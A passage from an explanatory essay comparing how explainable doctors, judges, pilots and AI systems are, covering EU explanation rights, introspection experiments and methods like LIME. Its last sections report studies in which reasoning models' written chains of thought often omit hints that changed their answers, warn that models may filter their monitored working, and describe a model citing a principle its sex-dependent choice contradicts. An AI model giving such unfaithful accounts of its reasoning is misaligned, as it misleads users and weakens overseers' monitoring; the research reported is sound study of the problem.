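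The right has one large gap, because it covers only solely automated decisions. If a bank manager turns down a loan on a hunch, this part of the GDPR doesn't require the manager to explain the hunch. But companies can't avoid the requirement merely by having an employee pass on a computer's verdict. According to *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* by Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the court had already held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

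### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which people also take part. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization makes based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the systems listed in Annex III, including AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, except those that help run critical infrastructure.

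It is unclear whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. Under Article 113, the EU AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems in Annex III, the rules now start on 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the postponement includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

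Article 86 is outside the postponed part, and the amending regulation doesn't change it. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Those rules also exempt some listed systems that pose little risk, so without them it is hard to say which systems the right covers. Until a court or legislator settles this, someone like CK has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

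Some systems may remain exempt even after December 2027. Under the European Union's amendments, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 also leaves out much of the AI that doctors and pilots use. Annex III lists a few medical uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, but medical AI is generally regulated as a product instead. If a hospital in the EU used a skin cancer classifier like DERM, Article 86 would not entitle its patients to an explanation of the result. They might have a claim under the GDPR if the hospital discharged them without a human decision. AI in aircraft falls mainly under aviation law, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to it directly.

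### The House of Lords proposal of 2018

Current EU law is considerably milder than what the House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee accepted that "full technical transparency" was difficult or even impossible for some systems, and not useful in many cases. But it considered some form of technical transparency imperative in certain safety-critical fields, including medicine, law and finance. According to Zerilli and colleagues, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI in those fields, even if these systems were less powerful and less accurate.

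Such a rule would clearly have held AI to a higher standard than people. The committee acknowledged that using only AI we fully understand would limit what AI can do. The NHS has since taken a different approach with DERM.

The proposal therefore matters mostly as history. Zerilli and colleagues were objecting to something real when they published their argument, but anyone who repeats it now should check whether the rule they object to exists. Under the GDPR, even the person with the strongest right to an explanation receives a simple account of how a company used their data, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a formula alone is not an adequate answer.

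### The four deciders compared

The table uses British law for doctors, general European practice for judges, international and American practice for pilots, and EU law for AI.

| Decider | What is due | Who can demand it | When | How close it comes to the actual process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Material risks, reasonable alternatives, clinical notes | Patients, the professional regulator, courts | Before treatment and in notes at the time; more after harm | The notes give the doctor's own account of findings and decisions |
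| Judge | Published reasons; most traditional juries give none | The parties, appeal courts, the public | With the judgment | The reasons must justify the decision but need not be what caused it |
| Pilot | Flight recordings, reports, interviews | Aviation authorities, accident investigators | Recordings during flight; the rest afterwards | Recorders capture words and actions, and investigators infer the thinking |
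| AI system | An account of how it used a person's data; under Article 86, its role in the decision | The person affected, regulators, courts | Usually on request, after the decision | The GDPR explanation must describe what the system actually did |

The law asks more of AI than of people when a private company makes the decision. CK had a right under Article 15 to learn how the decision to refuse her a phone contract was reached, because a computer made it. She would have had no such right if the manager of a phone shop had refused her because of her manner. The contrast with Taxquet is starker, as his jury sent him to prison for twenty years with four one-word answers. He did at least have a public trial where he could hear and challenge the evidence, while CK had no hearing, so she had a greater need for an explanation. But that doesn't justify asking less of the shop manager, who wouldn't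 have given her a hearing either.

Article 86 creates a similar inequality between people who use AI and people who don't. An employer who rejects a job applicant on the advice of a high-risk system would have to explain the main elements of the decision, but the Act would not require an explanation from an employer who rejects the same applicant after glancing at their CV.

Regulators can also examine AI in a way they cannot examine human experts. The European Union's amendments allow the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, to order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems and explain them.

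The law asks roughly the same of AI as of people when a decision already requires reasons. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give the people affected reasons for important decisions. An agency that starts using AI still has that duty, although scholars disagree about whether an approximate explanation constructed afterwards can fulfil it. Similarly, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a computer turned them down.

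AI faces weaker demands than people do in some fields where mistakes can kill. DERM gives no reasons to a patient it clears, while a dermatologist would normally give some if asked and would have to keep notes. Pilots fly with flight recorders. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically in much the same way, but the EU has postponed this and other requirements. The Act also obliges companies to report serious incidents, but FPF reported in July 2026 that the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on how to do so. Most AI systems also have no counterpart to the accident investigators who reconstructed Flight 1549, so a person harmed by an automated decision may have to find the error alone.

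## How well human experts know their own reasons

The equal opacity claim depends on how well experts can tell what caused their own decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are often wrong about this, and that their ability to invent reasons afterwards hides the mistakes. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to an "unshaven, dishevelled bloke". A loan officer with this bias is unlikely to record it in the file and may not be aware of it.

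### Mistaken reports of causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

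In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered a series of questions with the first thing that came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the matching answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

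Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, people explaining why they chose a stocking mention its knit but not its place on the table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason for liking it. If this theory is right, people should be accurate when the true cause is obvious, and a stranger should be able to explain their choices about as well as they can.

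Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb grades, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the actual influence by comparing people who had read a detail with people who hadn't. They also asked people who had never seen the file to guess how much each detail would influence the ratings. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

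| Quality | Match between participants' reports and the actual influence | Match between participants' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, and strangers guessed those influences just as well, because people share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. Participants' reports about the other three qualities were uninformative, though they still agreed with what strangers would have guessed. Doctors and judges may likewise report their reasons accurately because their training teaches them which factors should matter, but that training doesn't help them notice the effect of factors that shouldn't.

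Critics have attacked these experiments from the start. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have responded to cues about what the researchers expected. Other psychologists reanalysed the job application data and concluded that participants did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said their studies did not show that people could never be accurate.

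*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking survey tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, rather than whether they were aware of making it. Someone could accurately describe looking at each pair in turn without realizing that the order affected the result. This distinction may preserve introspection as a source of knowledge, but it does little to help a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know the cause.

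### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had misreported an influence, but they usually couldn't tell which people had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect misreports by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

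Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but no better when the two faces were less alike. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that participants were simply afraid to say something odd was going on. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers exchanged cinnamon-apple for bitter grapefruit.

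When participants were handed a photograph of a face they had rejected, they defended it with as much confidence, detail and emotion as a face they had chosen. Some of their reasons were certainly invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited the other woman's dark hair. Other reasons described the face they had originally chosen, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

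The reasons people gave for their real choices may well have been true. But a listener could not have used confidence or detail to distinguish them from the false reasons, and a patient or loan applicant often has nothing else to judge by.

### Accurate reports

People do much better when they weigh several factors openly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two groups that chose between homes, and 0.57 in a third group that chose between films.

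Participants could have achieved this by making plausible guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory would suggest. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the weights. The participants' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as these observers' inferences did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants evidently knew something that observers could not work out from the same choices. Decision scientists did not expect such accurate reports. When the researchers described the experiment to 147 of them, their average prediction for the correlation in the home studies was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

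However, the task made self-knowledge easier than it is at work. The researchers listed the nine attributes and told participants to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Participants were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. The list of attributes also didn't include anything like the position of a stocking on a table. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the considerations in front of them, but not whether anything else affected them.

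Training might improve how well people know their own reasons. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests testing whether people who learn to attend to their own thinking report their choices more accurately.

### Judges

Experts might know their reasons better than shoppers do, because they have learned what to weigh and often have to write down their reasons. Much of the evidence comes from judges, and none of the experiments below tested doctors or pilots.

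Judges are known to be influenced by anchoring, in which a number people have just seen affects the number they choose next. In 2006 the psychologist Birte Englich and colleagues reported an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled dice, loaded to add up to three or nine, before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled nine gave sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled three. Nobody would cite the dice as a reason for a sentence, and people are also poor at noticing how far an anchor has moved them. In one of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students said they had relied moderately on an anchor, whether it had affected their estimates heavily or not at all.

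Judges also disagree about the same case. In 1974, fifty American federal judges read identical files and proposed sentences. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty. Some differences between judges are stable enough to predict. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) uses the citations in judges' early opinions to forecast their later decisions. Disagreement alone doesn't show that judges misreport their reasons, because they may hold different views about punishment. To test whether they misreport them, researchers have to change a detail that shouldn't matter, then see whether it affects the judges' decisions and whether the judges mention it.

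In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of two defendants, who differed in legally irrelevant ways, and the researchers also varied a weak precedent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges affirmed the original decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

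This study resembles the stocking survey, but with federal judges instead of shoppers, and it supports the equal opacity claim more directly than any experiment on faces. But it included only 32 judges, and they may have been aware of their sympathies and not mentioned them. In that case, the reasons they gave were unfaithful, but not because they lacked self-knowledge.

A larger experiment, however, found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law made a difference. In it, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) again links the decisions of 31 federal judges to sympathy and not to law, and reports the opposite for 91 law students. Its experiment had the same design as the one in 2016, and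 if the judges were largely the same too, it is not independent confirmation. It is therefore uncertain how often sympathy decides cases, and the 2016 experiment shows only that written reasons can conceal it when it does.

News coverage can influence judges too. Several Australian states let a judge try a notorious case without a jury, on the assumption that judges are better than jurors at ignoring media coverage of the accused. In *Differential or deferential to media?* (2018), McEwen, Eldridge and Caruso review the psychological research behind this assumption. They conclude, in a passage that Zerilli and colleagues quote, that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, though they accept that the overwhelming majority of both do their utmost to be impartial. A judge who has tried hard to ignore the coverage will sincerely leave it out of the written reasons, even if it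 influenced the decision.

### Giving a reason as a commitment

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), the philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people often invent reasons without realizing it, but denies that this makes them as opaque as AI. In his view, someone who says "I did it because of this" seems to be reporting what is already in their mind, but they also commit to thinking and acting as a person with that reason would. If they don't, others will criticize them, so they tend to bring their later conduct into line with what they said. Philosophers call this process mindshaping.

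Peters gives the example of a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says that the applicant has too little relevant work experience. Soon afterwards, with no new evidence, the recruiter contradicts this reason, perhaps by hiring someone with even less experience. Colleagues who notice will accuse the recruiter of inconsistency rather than conclude that inexperience counts against applicants only some of the time. Peters argues that this reaction would be hard to explain if giving a reason didn't commit people to acting consistently with it. Because such accusations are fairly rare, he infers that people mostly do act consistently with the reasons they give. They could hardly do so if they were usually wrong about why they make their decisions.

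Later choice blindness experiments support part of this. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they kept choosing the face they had mistakenly defended as their choice over the one they had originally picked. In an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for the opposite view. Their attitudes still differed from their original ratings a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

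An explanation that was false when given can therefore become true of later decisions. Suppose the recruiter blamed the first rejection on inexperience, which had nothing to do with it. The recruiter may then start to look for experience, and later applicants who hear about this can prepare accordingly. According to Peters, AI lacks this self-correction when one program decides and a second explains, because the explanation doesn't affect how the first program decides the next case. This argument leaves open whether other kinds of AI explanation could shape a system's later decisions.

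But mindshaping doesn't help the first applicant. If the recruiter rejected them because of their accent, the explanation they received remains false even if the recruiter later comes to care about experience. The applicant may spend two years gaining experience to fix a problem they never had, without suspecting that they have grounds for a discrimination claim. Peters concedes that nobody can change the cause of a past decision, and his argument is about what the recruiter will do next.

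Commitment can also preserve an error. Participants in the later experiments became predictable by sticking to a preference the researchers had planted. A doctor who defends a wrong diagnosis with an invented reason might apply the same reason to the next patient.

Peters's inference from the rarity of accusations is also weak, because people have to notice an inconsistency before they can complain about it. A rejected applicant sees one decision and usually can't compare it with the others. Many reasons are vague enough to fit almost any decision. The judges who discussed the weak precedent could keep citing weak precedents for years while favouring the more sympathetic side, and nobody could accuse them of contradicting their stated reasons.

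The reply works best where other people regularly check decisions against the stated reasons, as Peters suggests they do in medicine and the courts. Having to write reasons may also make judges deliberate more, though Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions include few reasons or none. Peters also knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions, so the size of any human advantage is unknown.

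### Trained intuition

Peters's second argument is about experts who are certain of a decision but can't explain it. Medical students learn consciously which signs matter and why. With practice this reasoning becomes automatic, and years later a doctor may recognize a disease at once but have forgotten the reasons. The doctor can't explain the intuition, but it grew out of reasons that the profession had examined and taught. People can also deliberately retrain their automatic reactions, for example by deciding in advance how they will respond to a situation. A neural network, in contrast, finds its own correlations in the data, and often no one has checked whether they make sense.

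An intuition that began as sound reasoning deserves more trust than one that began as a prejudice, but its origin doesn't make it transparent. When a dermatologist calls a mole harmless at a glance, neither the patient nor the dermatologist can tell whether the judgment still follows the textbook signs or is now influenced by something else, such as an assumption about who gets skin cancer. Peters acknowledges that experts can absorb stereotypes and discriminatory habits in the same way as good professional norms. The contrast with AI is also less sharp than he suggests, since melanoma classifiers pick up many of the same signs as dermatologists.

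### Reasons in the background

In *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), a collection he edited with Jonas Miklavčič, the philosopher Vojko Strahovnik agrees that people and AI should meet the same standard, and that no other consideration justifies a stricter one for AI. But he thinks defenders of opaque AI underestimate how transparent people are, and so set the common standard too low.

Strahovnik traces the low estimate of how well people know their own reasons to social intuitionism, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral judgement. It holds that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons only when they have to justify themselves, so the reasons they give played no part in the judgement. An older theory holds that people reach judgements by consciously working through reasons. Strahovnik rejects both theories in favour of what he calls chromatic rationalism, which holds that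 many reasons influence a judgement without becoming conscious. For example, someone who believes that a cat is asleep on the next chair has evidence for this, even if they never reasoned through it. On this view, people who explain a judgement give some of the reasons that influenced it, but they can't identify all of them.

Strahovnik applies the distinction to a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans. An analyst could feed the network invented applicants and fit simple rules to its answers. Strahovnik regards this as fabricating reasons afterwards. The analyst could instead trace which of the network's last few units trigger which, to find what actually produced the decision. Strahovnik would let an opaque system propose decisions and then test them with an explainable method. If the two disagreed, the bank could investigate or let the explainable method overrule the opaque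 one.

If Strahovnik is right, holding humans and AI to the same standard no longer excuses opaque AI. But he offers no evidence of how often people state their real reasons, and the choice blindness experiments include both real and invented ones. The participant who praised a smile missing from the swapped photo was drawing on the original choice, as his model of judgement predicts, while the one who cited the hair of the woman they hadn't chosen was making up a reason. The model also does not solve the loan officer's problem. A liking for tidy applicants can influence a decision from the background just as a good reason can, and the officer may be unable to tell which one decided the outcome.

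### How much of the equal opacity claim survives

Peters accuses Zerilli and colleagues of moving from the claim that people are often mistaken about their motives to the claim that human decisions are never more transparent than AI decisions. The evidence supports the first claim, especially for influences that people wouldn't suspect, but not the second. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the cause was obvious, and the participants choosing homes and films knew better than observers how much weight they gave each factor. Accurate self-reports may not be unique to people, though, since *Self-Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models can also describe some of the processes behind their decisions.

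Whether Premise 2 holds, that human experts are at least as opaque as opaque AI systems, depends on what someone wants to know. A patient who asks which of the recognized signs counted most in a doctor's decision has some reason to trust the answer, particularly if the doctor weighed those signs consciously. An opaque classifier may provide no such answer. But a defendant who wants to know whether their looks or a newspaper story affected the verdict can't find out by asking the judge, who may not know either. On that question, the judge is about as opaque as the classifier and harder to test, because an engineer can run the same case through a classifier twice with one detail changed, while a judge would remember the first time.

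## What kind of explanation an AI system can give

Running a case twice with one detail changed can show that the detail affected a classifier's answer, but people who ask for an explanation usually want more. They may want to know which considerations led to the decision, or how the system works. Zerilli and colleagues think the considerations are enough. Their critics reply that this is sometimes the wrong kind of explanation, and that some systems can't provide it. Both sides wrote before the wide use of language models that produce explanations in ordinary sentences, so much of the evidence appeared after their arguments.

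### Three stances

Zerilli and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three stances from which one can explain behaviour. Suppose Mary decides to stay home on Saturday night. An explanation from the physical stance would describe the chemistry of her nerve cells. One from the design stance would describe how the parts of her brain work together to produce a decision. One from the intentional stance would cite her beliefs and desires: she spent too much last week and is saving for a home. This last explanation is the only one that Mary or her friends would think of giving.

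Design-level explanations use the design stance, and reason-giving explanations use the intentional stance. Dennett allows people to take the intentional stance towards machines too. A chess player can explain a computer's move by its "wish" to protect its queen, whether or not the computer has a mind, as long as attributing wishes to it reliably predicts its moves. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that Dennett also requires the intentional stance to predict something that the physical and design stances don't.

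### The case for reason-giving explanations

Zerilli and colleagues argue that giving reasons is enough to explain an AI decision because it is enough to explain a human one. People who ask why a bank refused them a loan want to know what set them apart from a successful applicant, and don't expect a complete list of causes. They also expect the bank to follow the rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice and mention only what is necessary and relevant. A description of a neural network's layers and weights would break those rules, as would a description of the loan officer's brain activity.

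Their examples come from Binns and colleagues (2018), who wrote four sample explanations for a car insurer whose algorithm predicts accidents.

| Kind of explanation | What the insurer tells the driver |
|---|---|
| Factor weights | Your age and experience greatly lowered your predicted risk. Your night trips raised it, and your mileage raised it a little. |
| What would have changed the outcome | You would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of your driving had been at night. |
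| A similar case | Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month, with a quarter of her trips at night, and had an accident the following year. |
| Similar people | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest tier. |

Zerilli and colleagues think the first two come closest to human reasons. A list of weights resembles a judge's sentencing remarks, and a driver who knows what would have changed the outcome can drive less at night. The Court of Justice suggested an explanation of the second kind in CK's case. The other two are weaker. Claire may have had her accident for some unrelated reason, and the percentage for night drivers doesn't show what counted against this driver.

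An insurer can find out what would have changed the outcome without knowing how the network works inside. It lowers the driver's share of night trips, runs the application again and sees whether the price changes. The result is faithful in a limited sense, because it describes what the system does with a slightly different application. But several changes might each have put the driver in the cheapest tier, and the insurer chooses which to mention.

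### When a machine malfunctions

In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had an automatic stability system that could push its nose down. The system relied heavily on one sensor. That sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, so the system pushed the nose down and the aircraft crashed.

Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash, which they misdate to 2017, to argue that reason-giving explanations are sometimes inadequate. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose. This explanation makes the system seem sensible, since lowering the nose would have been right if the belief had been true. But only a design-level explanation includes what Boeing's engineers most needed to know, that a single faulty sensor could bring down the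 aircraft.

Human behaviour sometimes calls for a design-level explanation too. If someone swears involuntarily because of a neurological disorder, anyone who knows this will cite the disorder rather than a desire to insult. The standard is the same for people and machines in this respect, but according to Günther and Kasirzadeh, what is feasible differs. Engineers can often explain how an algorithm's design produced its output, while neuroscientists can rarely do the same for a human decision.

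Günther and Kasirzadeh combine this with a principle that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that decision-makers should be as transparent as they reasonably can be. If algorithms can be more transparent than people, there is a default reason to demand more transparency from them. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms can be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue this, at least for design-level explanations. They add that people can redesign an algorithm far more easily than they can rewire a brain, and that this control makes people more responsible for what the algorithm does.

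The crash is a better example of a fault than of opacity. The stability system followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could read the design and find the weakness. After a similar accident with a neural network, they might identify the faulty sensor and still not understand why the network responded as it did. The example also concerns what investigators and engineers need. A driver who wants cheaper insurance would gain little from an explanation of the design, even if the insurer's engineers should have one. Responsibility for a design is a good reason to test and understand it, but it doesn't obviously create a duty to explain it to everyone it affects.

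### Features without names

The second objection concerns networks like the dog classifier, whose decisive feature may be a combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing in ordinary language. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper black box" if nobody can find out what its "reasons" are. One could still work out what would have changed its answer, for example that it would have found a dog if a certain pixel had been blue. But the colour of that pixel may make no difference in the next picture. An explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the network's behaviour fails Dennett's test, so it isn't a reason-giving explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only design-level explanations are available for these networks, at least until researchers find better methods.

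This objection is strongest when the inputs are pixels or sounds. An insurer's inputs already have names, such as mileage and age, and a driver can act on an explanation in those terms even if nobody can describe how the network combines them. DERM's input is a photograph, so the objection applies to it much more directly. But the proposed remedy, a design-level explanation, wouldn't help DERM's patients. If nobody can interpret the network's features, patients can't learn from a list of its layers and weights why it labelled a mole benign.

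### Simple models of complicated ones

Engineers have tried to get around the problem by fitting a second, simpler model to the first. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It takes one decision, creates many slightly altered versions of the case, and runs them all through the original system. It then looks for a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimizes

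L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original system, L measures how badly g reproduces f's answers, π gives more weight to versions that are close to the real case, and Ω penalizes complexity. For a patient with flu, the result might be a short list: sneezing, headache, no fatigue.

A small invented example shows how the list can mislead. Suppose the original system gives a score of 1 for flu if the patient has both sneezing and a headache, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible combinations of the two symptoms. If all four count equally, the straight-line formula that fits them best is

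score = −0.25 + 0.5 × sneezing + 0.5 × headache

The formula suggests that each symptom contributes half a point. In the original system, neither symptom contributes anything without the other.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose objection Günther and Kasirzadeh adopt, argues that this problem is unavoidable. If the simple model matched the original exactly, nobody would need the original. So the two must differ somewhere, and people who can't read the original can't tell where. For example, a system that predicts reoffending might rely on ethnicity, while the simple model uses age instead because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The simple model would still match most of the system's predictions, but a defendant who read it wouldn't learn of the discrimination. Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start.

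Part of this objection applies to human explanations too, since people also leave things out. An incomplete explanation can still be faithful to the factors it mentions. The ethnicity example is more serious because the explanation includes a factor that played no part, and the mistake is harder to notice because the explanation still predicts answers well.

### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

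Language models seem to offer what Zerilli and colleagues wanted. They are neural networks that produce text, so anyone can ask one for its reasons. Developers have also trained "reasoning models" to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this working is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers use much the same method as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. They add something that might influence the answer, confirm that it did, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

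In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were suggestions from the user, while others were clues in the question's metadata or in information the model shouldn't have used. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

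In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model family and training method mattered more than model size. When the hint was a user's suggestion, models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of the cases where it influenced their answer.

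The models sometimes mentioned the hints, while none of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings. This difference favors the models less than it first appears to, because the hints were explicit clues to the answer, whereas a shopper had no reason to suspect that position mattered. A student who copied an answer from a note would know where it came from, so leaving out the note would be closer to concealment than to ignorance.

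Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap and warns that the working is less useful for monitoring if models filter out what it contains. A bank that showed a loan applicant only the final answer might be giving them the less faithful text. But a word search can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting that it determined the answer, and final answers may omit hints simply because they are shorter.

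The rates also depend on who or what does the judging. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points. The type of hint matters too. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a single faithfulness score for a model to hold for medical or lending decisions.

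### Explanations as a basis for prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with planted hints only check for failures, and that newer models are influenced by such hints less often. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

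If the second model is right a proportion A of the time without explanations and B with them, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A)

The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove. For example, if they raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, they would remove 10 of the 30 errors in every hundred predictions, for a score of about 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and had five other models make the predictions. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested human users as well as language models, also had positive results.

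Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, though nothing in its stated principle suggested that sex would matter.

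That example is not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures occur because a complicated judgment is hard to put into words, rather than because the models are trying to hide bias. They also caution that their score is an average, and that a model with a motive to mislead might behave differently.

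In a further test, they replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Models' explanations of their own decisions therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider's don't, but most of the benefit came from what an outsider could also have written. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when strangers guessed what job-file readers would report. The people choosing rental homes had a clearer advantage over observers, although the two studies measured it differently.

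Mayne and colleagues provide the AI half of the comparison between human and AI explanations that Peters found missing. For the human half, researchers would need to have doctors or loan officers explain a decision and then decide a similar case, and test whether observers could predict the second decision from the explanation.

### Reports about internal states

*Self-Interpretability* tested whether models could report preferences that researchers had trained into them. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and left those weights out of the training examples. They then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlations between the reported weights and those the models actually used were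 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without this training scored close to zero, so common sense couldn't explain the result.

Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters the models had not practised reporting on, approaching the 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes. It also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't given them. However, the models may have learned to describe the preferences while learning to follow them, in which case they didn't need to examine themselves when asked.

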